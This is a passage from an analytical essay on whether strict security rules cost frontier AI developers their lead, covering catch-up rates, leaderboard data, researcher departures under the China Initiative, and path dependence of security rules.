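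A developer that still leads after its strict year has nobody ahead to learn from. If it began with a two-month lead and lost 1.2 months, it leads by 0.8 months. Its rivals learn from it, though, and would have reduced the two-month lead too. With *k* at 0.1 and *r* at zero, the two-month lead would have shrunk to one month after seven months, and the actual lead shrinks to 0.4 months. The developer's disadvantage falls from 1.2 months to 0.6, but only because it would have lost much of its lead anyway.

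Security also changes *k*. Developers keep their methods secret partly to make it harder for rivals to learn from them. But if all developers adopted strict security rules, a company that had fallen behind would have less to learn from and would take longer to catch up with the leaders.

### How closely followers trail leaders

Followers in the AI race have not fallen steadily further behind so far, as they should have if a lead compounded strongly. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, thinks test results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 have made the American lead less clear.

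Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are another useful group of followers. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best of them were three months behind the best closed models, and it puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

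These figures are less exact than they look. Open-weight models trail by an average of four months and eight points, but at 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The two can differ because the top score rises in jumps, so just after a jump a follower can be close behind in time but far behind in points. As scaling01 points out, one can also measure the lag backwards, as the time since the leader was where the follower is now, or forwards, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. These measures will differ if the follower's research is about to speed up or slow down.

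The industry analysts SemiAnalysis describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others identify what it did, reproduce it and catch up. They estimate that the time open models take to match the first closed model of their kind has halved with each generation. Distillation shortens this delay, and an announcement can too. Forethought argues that OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first large reasoning model, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance improved with computing power.

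The largest lead on record also disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model overtook it on Epoch AI's index for almost a year. OpenAI also had far more users than anyone else. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if scale and experience gave a leader a growing advantage, OpenAI's programmers should have used what they learned to pull further ahead. "It simply did not happen," he writes. This is one case, from before AI could do much AI research, but it is the one in which a lead had the best chance to grow.

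However, a steady lag doesn't prove that a slowed developer would catch up. If it takes about four months to work out and reproduce what a leader has done, copying can bring a company no closer than four months behind. A frontier developer that has lost 1.2 months is already closer than that. It might learn faster than open-weight developers do, since staff move between the leading companies and take knowledge with them, but the data on open models can't show whether it does.

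Copying cannot supply computing power either. Brundage attributed much of the American companies' lead over the Chinese developer DeepSeek to their larger stock of chips, and he warned that DeepSeek could catch up if China directed more of its chips there. A frontier developer slowed only by its security rules still has its chips, so in that respect it has a better chance of catching up than most companies in these comparisons.

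### What a company gains from being ahead

A better model brings in more money, which buys more chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives the example of coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software autonomously. These agents brought Anthropic a great deal of revenue and also speed up AI research, so a lead in them should help a company in both ways. Anthropic was well ahead in coding agents, but OpenAI stayed within reach, and by the time of its GPT-5.5 model many people rated the two companies' products about equal.

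Research spending also depends only loosely on sales. AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money, so a company that falls a month behind may not have to cut its research if its investors stay confident. More revenue for the leader lengthens a rival's lag only if the rival loses out as a result, for example because the leader wins a customer or buys chips that the rival would otherwise have had.

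AI that does research is the newest way an advantage might grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to working with agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate even if staff and computing power did not grow.

Their calculation assumes that the efficiency of AI methods keeps pace with research effort in the long run, because both have roughly tripled each year. When efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, the score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5) for the acceleration to sustain itself.

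The best available estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best Claude models had by then gained about 16 points since the company launched its coding agent, and a 9 per cent gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of four. The engineers probably overestimated, so the true gain is likely to be lower. On these numbers, AI is not yet speeding up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without more staff and chips.

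The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the effect of better models on the pace of research the most uncertain link in the chain, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

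Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic tested whether Claude or its human researchers made better decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 won half of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work.

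Research also needs experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work besides its final training runs. If a company had a million automated researchers but no spare chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments. In that case, a lead in AI labour would be worth less than a lead in chips.

Even strong feedback from AI labour doesn't necessarily lengthen a lag. A follower gets the same help when its own models become good enough, so the lag in months stays fixed even as the gap in capability widens. The lag grows if the leader can also use its advantage to take chips, customers or staff from the follower. A follower may be able to use the leader's best model for some of its own research if the leader sells it to everyone rather than keeping it for its own staff.

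Rules that keep researchers from using the newest models also slow research more as AI labour improves. If a new model would double the speed of a company's research, six months without it would set the company back three months, even if the other rules didn't slow it at all.

### Comparing a lag with actual leads

In July 2026 Epoch AI published figures on how long models stay at the top of its index. GPT-4 stayed there for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows how long a developer would have to work under strict rules to lose that much time, and how long all American developers would have to do so to lose their lead over China. It assumes that rivals continue at normal speed and that the lag neither shrinks nor grows on its own.

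| Slowdown | Time to lose seven weeks | Time to lose four months (smallest US lead over China since 2023) | Time to lose seven months (average US lead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 16 months | 40 months | 70 months |
| 25 per cent | 6 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 50 per cent | 3 months | 8 months | 14 months |

A typical model spent seven weeks at the top, but a company's lead can last longer because Epoch AI counts each model separately. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI was at the top for 194 days in a row, more than six months.

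A model can also spend weeks at the top when its maker has no lead. Suppose two equally good companies each release a model every 14 weeks, staggered seven weeks apart, and each new model is slightly better than the last. Each company then spends seven weeks at the top and seven weeks in second place. If one company slipped by a week, each of its models would come out a week late but would still reach the top.

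Many changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI records a new leader whenever the top score rises, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

Comparing scores gives a more direct estimate of a lead. In September 2026, Lee and Barry gave 166 points to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. (Another of Epoch AI's pages puts Astra at 167.) Two points are worth about 1.7 months at the recent rate of progress, so if OpenAI had worked at 90 per cent of normal speed for a year, it would have lost most of Astra's lead. But Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164 on tests of software engineering, so which company leads, and by how much, depends on the field.

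These comparisons fit Brundage's judgement that no company is more than a few months ahead. If so, a 10 per cent slowdown would do serious harm over a year or two but little over a few months. With a 50 per cent slowdown, a company could lose its position in a single quarter.

### Losses to the company, the country and the world

A country with several strong developers is partly protected against excessive caution at any one of them, because a delay at one company can set the country back by less. Suppose an American developer leads another American developer by 1.7 months, and strict rules delay it by three months. Its rival now has the best American model, and the country is 1.7 months behind where it would have been. It would be no further behind if the first company had lost a whole year.

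This protection fails if all American developers slow down together. Losing three months would use up less than half of their average lead over China since 2023, but most of their smallest lead in that period.

Much of what a single company loses goes to its rivals. If its customers buy a rival's model that is nearly as good, the rival gains roughly what the company loses, and the customers lose only the difference in quality. A company's own estimate of what security costs it will therefore usually be higher than the cost to society.

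If every developer slows down equally, the remaining loss is the longer wait for each new model. Suppose a future model would help doctors save 1,000 people a month. If it arrived 1.2 months late, 1,200 people would die whom it would have helped save. That loss doesn't compound, but later progress can't undo it. Likewise, if the model turned out to do more harm than good, the delay would spare people 1.2 months of the harm.

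### Deadlines and prizes for coming first

Even a temporary lag does permanent damage if something irreversible happens before the developer catches up. For example, a government might plan to award a ten-year contract on 1 June to the company with the best model. With a lag of 1.2 months, a developer that would have been ready on 15 May would not be ready until 20 June. It would miss the contract even if it caught up completely by Christmas.

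In a race with a deadline, the lag on that day is what matters, and this affects when a developer should accept a slowdown. Suppose a developer can work at 90 per cent of normal speed either for a year that ends two years before the deadline or for only the last four months before it. If the lag shrinks by 10 per cent a month, the early slowdown leaves a lag of 0.1 months at the deadline and the late one leaves 0.4. If the lag doesn't shrink, the early slowdown leaves 1.2 months and the late one still leaves 0.4. The case for introducing strict security late is therefore strongest where lost time is hard to recover.

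A race with one prize ends when the first competitor finishes, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Suppose a developer expects to reach some decisive capability two months before its only rival, but luck makes the actual lead vary around that figure, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of four months. Its chance of winning is 69 per cent. A lag of 1.2 months lowers that to 58 per cent, and a lag of three months lowers it to 40 per cent. If luck plays a larger part and the standard deviation is 12 months, a lag of 1.2 months lowers the chance only from 57 to 53 per cent.

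Theft can also cause a developer to lose the race. Suppose, in the case with four months of luck, that a theft would give the rival everything the developer has and leave each company with an even chance of winning. Security that made theft impossible but delayed the developer by 1.2 months would improve its chance of winning only if the theft was otherwise more than 59 per cent likely. Preventing misuse of a stolen model would be a separate reason to accept the delay.

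Thiergart thinks that once AI does much of the work of AI research, a developer that suffers sabotage might have only days, weeks or months to recover, and might already have lost the race for good. A delay of the same length caused by security rules would put the developer in the same position. But her point also supports strict security, because weak defences make sabotage easier.

AI might not offer a prize of this kind. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world economically if growth kept accelerating. The country, or a group of allies trading together, would need to start with more than half of world output and make a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to its argument, and expects a lot of it by default because American companies would compete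 to sell AI to factories abroad. It thinks a single company is less likely to be able to outgrow the world, but still finds this "strikingly plausible".

Time lost to security is thus most likely to be permanent when leaders can keep their methods secret. If secrets leak quickly, a slowed developer can catch up and the winner can't keep its advantage. Strict security that works makes being first more valuable, so a developer loses more with each month it spends putting that security in place.

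## Whether researchers leave, and whether they can be replaced

A developer can't make up lost months without good researchers, and strict security may drive some of them away. The loss of researchers is permanent only if they dislike the rules enough to leave or turn down offers, the developer can't replace them, and they stay away after it lifts the rules.

Some researchers who dislike strict security rules will stay, and some of those who leave can be replaced or will return. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers adopts strict rules and 300 of them dislike the rules. If one in six of those 300 leaves, the developer loses 50 people. If it finds equally good successors for all but ten, and one of those ten later returns, it has permanently lost nine researchers. An estimate based only on a survey of complaints would have been more than 30 times as high.

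A citizens-only rule removes foreign staff whatever they think of it, so the damage depends almost entirely on whether the developer can replace them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 46 per cent of the roughly 34,000 people who earned US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020 held temporary visas, and that more than a third of those visa holders came from China.

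### What researchers will accept in return for pay

Scientists trade freedom for money. Postdoctoral biologists often receive several job offers at once, and among the offers made to the same person, those that left more room for science tended to pay less, even among jobs outside universities. Comparing different people hides this trade-off, because the most able people attract both more money and more freedom.

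A developer can offer higher pay to make up for stricter rules, but the amount needed varies greatly from person to person. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation than those who valued it for advancing knowledge. Scientists with more ability and better training wanted more compensation.

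This makes a uniform bonus inefficient. If a developer pays 1,000 researchers an extra $100,000 a year each and this keeps 50 who would have left, it spends $2 million a year for each person it keeps. Much of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway, and the bonus may still be too small to keep the most able. The developer could instead raise pay only for those it most fears losing, if it knows who they are.

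These scientists were considering jobs in another field, and people may accept jobs that don't match the preferences they state in a survey. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods unpublished, so researchers who care most about publishing may never have applied. A further limit on publishing would probably bother the remaining staff less than it would bother a university scientist. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a rule against discussing work with colleagues, which would take away a freedom the staff still have.

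### How much people mind being watched

Strict security also means more monitoring. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 workplace and laboratory samples. Monitoring had small correlations with job satisfaction (−0.10) and stress (0.11). In a company that monitors half its staff, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that the typical monitored employee is less satisfied than about 58 per cent of the unmonitored ones. With no correlation, the figure would be 50 per cent.

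Monitoring had almost no relationship with performance (−0.01) and a small positive one with counterproductive behaviour (0.09), a category that includes working less than agreed and wasting the company's resources. The second result might worry a company that monitors staff to catch disloyal insiders, since some people may react badly to being distrusted, but these behaviours are very different from stealing model weights.

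The effect could be larger at an AI developer. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate it, and the workplace studies came mostly from call centres, where the work is already standardised and closely watched. Researchers used to working independently have more freedom to lose. But the effect could also be smaller, because performance targets seemed to make it worse and security software needn't measure anyone's output. The analysis didn't examine quitting, so it supports the claim that monitoring makes jobs slightly less pleasant, but not that people leave because of it.

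A developer can also reduce the effect of monitoring on staff. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that employees had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Telling staff that every request for the weights is logged should therefore cause less resentment than secretly reading their messages.

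### How many people act on their fears

The best evidence on how many researchers leave comes from a much harsher kind of security, the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. By 2022 the programme had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. Most of its academic targets were of Chinese origin, and the most common accusation was that they hadn't disclosed links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants. Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

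The comparison with an AI developer is imperfect. Fear of prosecution is a far stronger reason to leave than an approval form or a ban on phones. But leaving was also harder, because a scientist who wanted to escape the China Initiative had to move abroad, while someone who dislikes one AI company's rules may only have to change employers.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey relied on volunteers, and its organisers warn that this probably exaggerated the Initiative's effect. Respondents also feared anti-Asian violence, which was nearly as common a reason for feeling unsafe as government investigations, and 83 per cent had been insulted outside work in the previous year.

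Among respondents who wanted to avoid applying for federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability if they made a mistake in a form. SL4 and SL5 rules would require staff at AI developers to disclose relationships or foreign contacts, and honest employees may likewise fear the consequences of an error. A company could reduce this fear by promising not to punish mistakes that people correct, but it couldn't promise that prosecutors would do the same.

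Far fewer researchers left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues describe the number who had returned to China as very small relative to the number of Chinese-American scientists and engineers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

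Thirteen departures in six years is a rate of about 2.3 per cent a year. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced people who earned US doctorates in science and engineering from 1980 to 2019 and went on publishing. About 10 per cent left the country within five years, or roughly 2 per cent a year, and 25 per cent left within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20 and 30 per cent. This larger group includes Americans and consists of recent graduates, but the comparison gives no sign that the leading Chinese AI researchers left at an unusually high rate.

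Other evidence does suggest that the Initiative made some people leave. Departures of Chinese scientists from the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to the published version of Xie and colleagues' study, as reported in AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023). Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the research, puts the increase after 2018 at 75 per cent, which implies about 1,500 departures in 2018. If departures had kept growing at their average rate for 2010 to 2018, there would have been about 1,800 in 2021. The actual number was about 800 higher. Some of those 800 may have left because of the pandemic or China's growing research budgets.

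Another common type of evidence, data on people still in their posts, is much weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had joined since 2018, which the paper treats as a sign that tensions had driven out more experienced colleagues. But their cumulative number had grown by about 10 per cent a year, and at that rate about half would have joined in the last seven years even if nobody had left. Without data on those who left, the paper can't distinguish heavy departures from rapid hiring.

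### The people who stay, and those who never come

Departures may be the smallest part of the loss. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied how rising US-China tensions affected researchers. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period, so that changes affecting both cancel out. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive, and their rate of exit rose by 10 per cent. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating.

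These percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose an employer with 1,000 researchers normally loses 20 a year. If the rate of exit rises by 10 per cent, it loses 22. If the 978 who stay become 8 per cent less productive, the loss is equal to about 78 researchers. If it would otherwise have hired 300 people and 15 per cent of them now don't come, it has to find 45 others. An employer that looked only at its retention figures would see just the two extra departures.

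An AI developer might not see the same drop in productivity. University scientists depend on grants, and 45 per cent of past federal grant holders in Xie and colleagues' survey now wanted to avoid applying. Many also worried about collaborating with people in China. A company pays for its own research and already limits outside collaboration, so these concerns would affect it less. Still, a developer that judges its security rules only by resignations could conclude that they do no harm even as the remaining staff's work gets worse.

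Flynn and colleagues attribute their results mainly to perceived hostility, since changes in formal policy alone can't explain them. This suggests that how a developer treats people matters, as well as its written rules. Searching everyone's bags may annoy everyone a little, but searching only Chinese employees' bags may drive away people whom no rule forces to leave.

### Where else a researcher can go

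Pay helps keep researchers in the United States. Times Higher Education reports that Silicon Valley companies often pay two or three times as much as big Chinese technology companies. It interviewed Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who thinks Chinese pay is catching up and that ambitious scientists can now do leading work in China. But she says that returning researchers face "unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints" and that some lose their international collaborators. So someone who leaves an American company to escape restrictions may face more of them in China.

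The same advantages don't keep anyone at a particular American company. The nearby competitor in Brundage's example could offer similar pay, plenty of chips and many of the same research problems. If only one developer adopts strict rules, its staff can escape them by moving to a rival, without giving up much. If its rivals adopt equally strict rules, the main alternatives are universities and smaller companies, which offer less computing power.

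A sense of mission might persuade people to put up with the rules, but it doesn't stop them from considering other places. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology and 61 per cent had thought about leaving, so at least half felt both ways. Commitment to the mission may help explain why so few of them left.

National rules also affect people who haven't yet entered the country. An American researcher who dislikes a rule that binds every American developer has no freer developer nearby to join, but a foreign student can choose another country before starting a career. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed US doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years, at least through 2018. In a 2024 survey, Chinese graduate students in US science and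 engineering programmes were roughly evenly divided between planning to stay and planning to return. ICAS, a think tank, calls this a reversal from a stay rate of 87 per cent a decade earlier. But that comparison sets students' plans against what earlier graduates did, and some who plan to leave may change their minds.

### Whether anyone can fill the gap

When an ordinary researcher leaves, the loss lasts only until a replacement is fully productive. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 researchers leave. If each job stays empty for six months and each new employee works at half speed for another six, the developer loses nine months of work per job, or about 37 years in total. That is nearly 4 per cent of its research labour for the year, or about two weeks' progress if progress depends only on labour.

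Suppose instead that five of the 50 each contributed as much as ten average researchers, and that their replacements are only average. The developer then has 4.5 per cent less research labour than before. On the same assumption, it falls another 16 days behind every year until it finds or trains equally good people.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found a similar contrast between temporary and lasting losses by comparing the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with the bombing of German university buildings and equipment in the Second World War. A department that lost 10 per cent of its human capital produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run, and its output stayed lower in the long run. Losing star scientists did particular harm. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital cut a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output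 later recovered.

This is the best historical evidence that a research institution may never make up for the people it loses, but the circumstances were extreme. The government forced the scientists out; they didn't resign over inconvenient rules. German universities then had to recruit under a regime that had driven away many of the people they might have hired. An AI developer with unpopular security can still recruit from around the world and offer far more money. It also depends much more on equipment than a 1930s university department did, so losing a tenth of its chips could hurt it more than losing a tenth of its rooms would have hurt such a department.

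The damage to a developer depends on who leaves. *The Price of Silence* found that abler scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, so they may be more likely to leave. Yet Shvadron and colleagues found that people who stayed in the United States had been slightly more productive, on average, than those who left, with 2.5 per cent more publications in their first five years. Among scientists with any patents on the discoveries in their papers, those who stayed had about 17 per cent more such patents per publication. The better scientists may have chosen to stay, or working in the United States may have made those who stayed more productive.

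An average over thousands of scientists can also hide the loss of a few exceptional ones. Times Higher Education reports that only ten researchers had returned to China, but that Sheehan and Zhuang described them as having "very high impact". A company whose progress depends on a few people can have a high retention rate and still lose someone it can't replace.

Those people take with them some knowledge that is hard to write down. Lee worries most about losing this tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. A successor can read old code and experiment reports, but may need years to learn which ideas looked promising but failed. Compartmentalisation could make this worse, because fewer colleagues know enough about the departing person's work to continue it.

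When a researcher leaves, a country can keep more of the benefit of their work than a company can. In Shvadron and colleagues' study of scientists who left the United States, US organisations made about 70 per cent of the world's patent citations to the scientists' work before they left, and 50 per cent of citations to work they published afterwards. The share from organisations in the destination country rose from 2 to 10 per cent. The United States therefore still used much of their research. But these scientists published their results, whereas a researcher who joins a rival frontier developer may publish very little, in which case their former employer loses both their work and the chance to read about it.

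### Whether people return when the rules go

The available counts aren't enough to tell whether departures fell after the China Initiative ended in name in early 2022. Xie and colleagues' data end in 2021. A study from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, described by Times Higher Education, includes only one year after the end was announced. Later counts, including those in Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025), come from newspapers and broadcasters.

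| Who counted | Which people | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, via AsAmNews | Chinese scientists leaving the US for any country | 900 a year, rising to 2,621 | 2010 to 2021 |
| Stanford researchers, via Times Higher Education | Ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from any country | 31 a year, rising to 1,409 | 2004 to 2022 |
| The Washington Post, via Times Higher Education | Departures from the US since 2011 | About 850 in total | 2011 to 2025 |
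| CNN, via Times Higher Education | Established and rising scientists moving full-time from the US to China | At least 85 in total, more than half in 2025 | January 2024 to November 2025 |

These numbers can't form a single series. The Washington Post's total for about 14 years is less than a third of Xie and colleagues' count for 2021 alone, so the two must have counted very different groups. We can't infer that departures collapsed by comparing CNN's 85 with the earlier thousands, or that they never fell from the increase in 2025.

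The pressure also didn't clearly stop in 2022. Xie and colleagues say that the Initiative's "substantive operations" continued after its name was dropped. The second Trump administration later cut research budgets and increased scrutiny of foreign scientists, so departures in 2025 may reflect these new policies rather than lingering fear of the Initiative. Even a clear fall in departures wouldn't show that anyone had come back.

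People who leave also build lives elsewhere. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who directed a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in 2019 that he planned to return to China. By 2022 he was running an institute for AI at Peking University. An American university that wanted him back would have to offer more than the end of an unpopular policy, because he would be giving up what he had built in China.

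A researcher who leaves one San Francisco company for another can return much more easily than one who emigrates. They may still live in the same house and know their former colleagues, and their old employer can invite them back when the rules end and match their new pay. Judging by the China Initiative would therefore probably overstate how hard it is to recover people who left for a nearby rival, though it is a better guide to those who emigrated. A company that recovers a researcher after a year still loses that year's work and can't take back what the rival learned from them.

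### The data that would settle it

The trial described earlier, in which a developer draws lots to decide which teams adopt strict rules first, could measure resignations as well as research speed. But resignations are rare, so detecting a change in them would require much larger groups than measuring speed. Suppose 10 per cent of researchers normally leave each year and strict rules raise the rate to 15 per cent. A six-month trial would need about 1,470 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if people in the same team tend to leave together. Even a year-long trial would need about 680 per group. Most developers would have to combine their results with other companies' results.

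Each company would record where departing researchers went, because joining a rival, taking a university job and moving abroad have different consequences. An outside interviewer could ask them why they left six months later, when they have less reason to be polite about the company. To find out whether they can be replaced, the company would record how long each job stayed empty, and senior researchers would compare the successor's work after a year with that of the person who left.

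A developer could get an answer sooner by experimenting with job offers. If it has similar openings in teams with ordinary security rules and teams with strict ones, it could assign suitable candidates to them at random, describe the rules honestly and compare how many accept. With about 350 offers of each kind, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70 to 60 per cent. It could then vary the pay to find out how much more it would have to offer for the strict teams to match the others' acceptance rate, and whether the best candidates ask for more.

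Finding out whether people return would take longest. When a developer lifts its security rules, it could invite back everyone who left because of them and record who accepts within two years and on what terms. It would also need to make similar offers to people who left for other reasons, since some of those who return would have come back even if the rules had stayed.

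## Whether restrictive rules and habits outlast their reasons

A developer can invite people back only after it lifts the rules that drove them away, and it may never get around to lifting them. Even if it does, staff may carry on as if the rules were still in force. Either way, the developer keeps losing time to excessive security after the threat has passed, with no fixed end.

### What path dependence means

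Path dependence is the tendency of an arrangement to outlast its reasons because of earlier choices. The idea comes from the economics of technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A chance event gives one technology a small early advantage, which attracts more users and improves it further. Eventually everyone may be stuck with it, even if another would have served them better. Railway gauges work the same way, because a railway gains more from a gauge when more of the lines it connects to use it, as the economic history article *Path Dependence* explains.

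*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) applies the idea of path dependence to organisations. An organisation starts with a fairly free choice. One option then begins to reinforce itself and the alternatives become steadily less attractive, until the organisation keeps repeating the old choice even when a better one is available. Organisations, unlike markets, have managers who can give orders, so Sydow and colleagues expect a narrow range of behaviour rather than complete rigidity.

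Path dependence differs from ordinary stubbornness because it reinforces itself, so changing course gets harder over time. A company that keeps using a secure building only because it paid $50 million for it is making a mistake, but it could leave next year as easily as this year.

Suppose a developer loses two weeks of research a year to a rule. Each year engineers build more tools around the rule, which adds a week to the work of removing it. Managers who look two years ahead would expect to gain four weeks by removing it, so removal is worthwhile to them only in the first four years. In general, removal is worthwhile until year *dH*/*k*, where *d* is the research time lost to the rule each year, *H* is how many years ahead managers look, and *k* is the work added to removal each year. Managers who looked five years ahead would still remove this rule in year nine.

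A developer may not be able to tell in advance which rules will last. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) found that knowing the conditions of supply and demand isn't enough to predict which technology will win.

### How security could lock itself in

Sydow and colleagues identify four self-reinforcing mechanisms, and it isn't hard to imagine each of them in a secure company.

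- **Coordination:** a rule makes people predictable to one another, so it becomes more useful as more colleagues follow it.
- **Complementarity:** practices that fit together are hard to change separately. If a developer designs its research tools for machines with no internet access, it has to change the tools and the procedures together.
- **Learning:** people get faster at what they repeat. A researcher who has spent three years working through a restricted interface may be slower at first with direct access.
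- **Expectations:** people copy what they expect others to do. A researcher who expects other teams to keep their results to themselves has little reason to share first.

Recruitment could also reinforce strictness. A strict company attracts people who don't much mind strictness. These employees don't push for change, and the next applicants see a workforce that accepts the rules. A security department may also keep growing if each new rule needs staff to run it and those staff propose further rules.

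Fear of blame can also keep a bad rule in place for years. Suppose a rule costs a company $10 million a year, and dropping it would add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft. The added expected loss is $5 million a year, so the company should drop the rule. But the manager who drops it may lose her job if a theft follows, and she gets no share of the $5 million saved. Fear of blame isn't path dependence in the strict sense, though, unless it grows as the rule ages.

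Controls can also produce the behaviour that seems to justify them. Sydow and colleagues describe managers who assume employees are lazy, supervise them tightly, see them become passive, and conclude that their assumption was right. A security team that monitors resentful staff might similarly see more rule-breaking and respond with more monitoring. The studies described earlier found only a weak link between monitoring and bad behaviour, so I don't expect this cycle to escalate much by itself.

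How long a restriction takes to reverse depends on what kind it is. A company can cancel a written rule in a day, although getting everyone to agree may take months. Raising a bandwidth cap only requires changing settings, while moving research out of an air-gapped building requires finding other machines and rebuilding the tools. To change a habit, the company can only change what it rewards and wait for employees to adjust.

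### What remained after wartime secrecy

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), a later version of Gross's study of wartime secrecy orders on patents, describes how the orders ended and what effects lasted.

Reviewers from four agencies had to agree before an order could be lifted, which took two to six months. A document from 1945 describes a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. The wartime research office's records list only 311 of 4,837 orders, or about 6 per cent, as rescinded. But one agency reviewed 1,700 of its cases in 1944, and nearly all of those orders were no longer in force by September 1945.

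In August 1945 officials agreed that every order would end on 30 November unless an agency asked to keep it. By the end of the year fewer than 800 of the roughly 11,200 orders were left, mostly on nuclear energy. Most of the orders had lost their purpose because the war was over, but the new default surely helped too, since agencies no longer had to make an effort to lift an order, only to keep one.

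The power to issue new orders survived the war, and Congress extended it in a 1951 law that limited each order to a year unless an agency renewed it and gave applicants a way to appeal. The government made roughly one application in 25 secret during the war, but only about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Nuclear technology gave Congress a new reason for the law, so this isn't a clear case of a rule outliving its purpose.

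The effect on some firms lasted longer than the secrecy orders. Gross compared patenting before and after the war among firms that had received at least one order, according to the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. Firms with a larger share became less likely to patent in the affected fields, and the difference persisted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and firms without wartime research contracts.

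Gross suggests that changing the direction of research is expensive, so a firm that had already changed direction had little reason to change back. He can't rule out that the peacetime law kept firms away, or that some of them went on inventing but stopped applying for patents.

Sales seem to have recovered much faster. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from patents filed between 1940 and 1945. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

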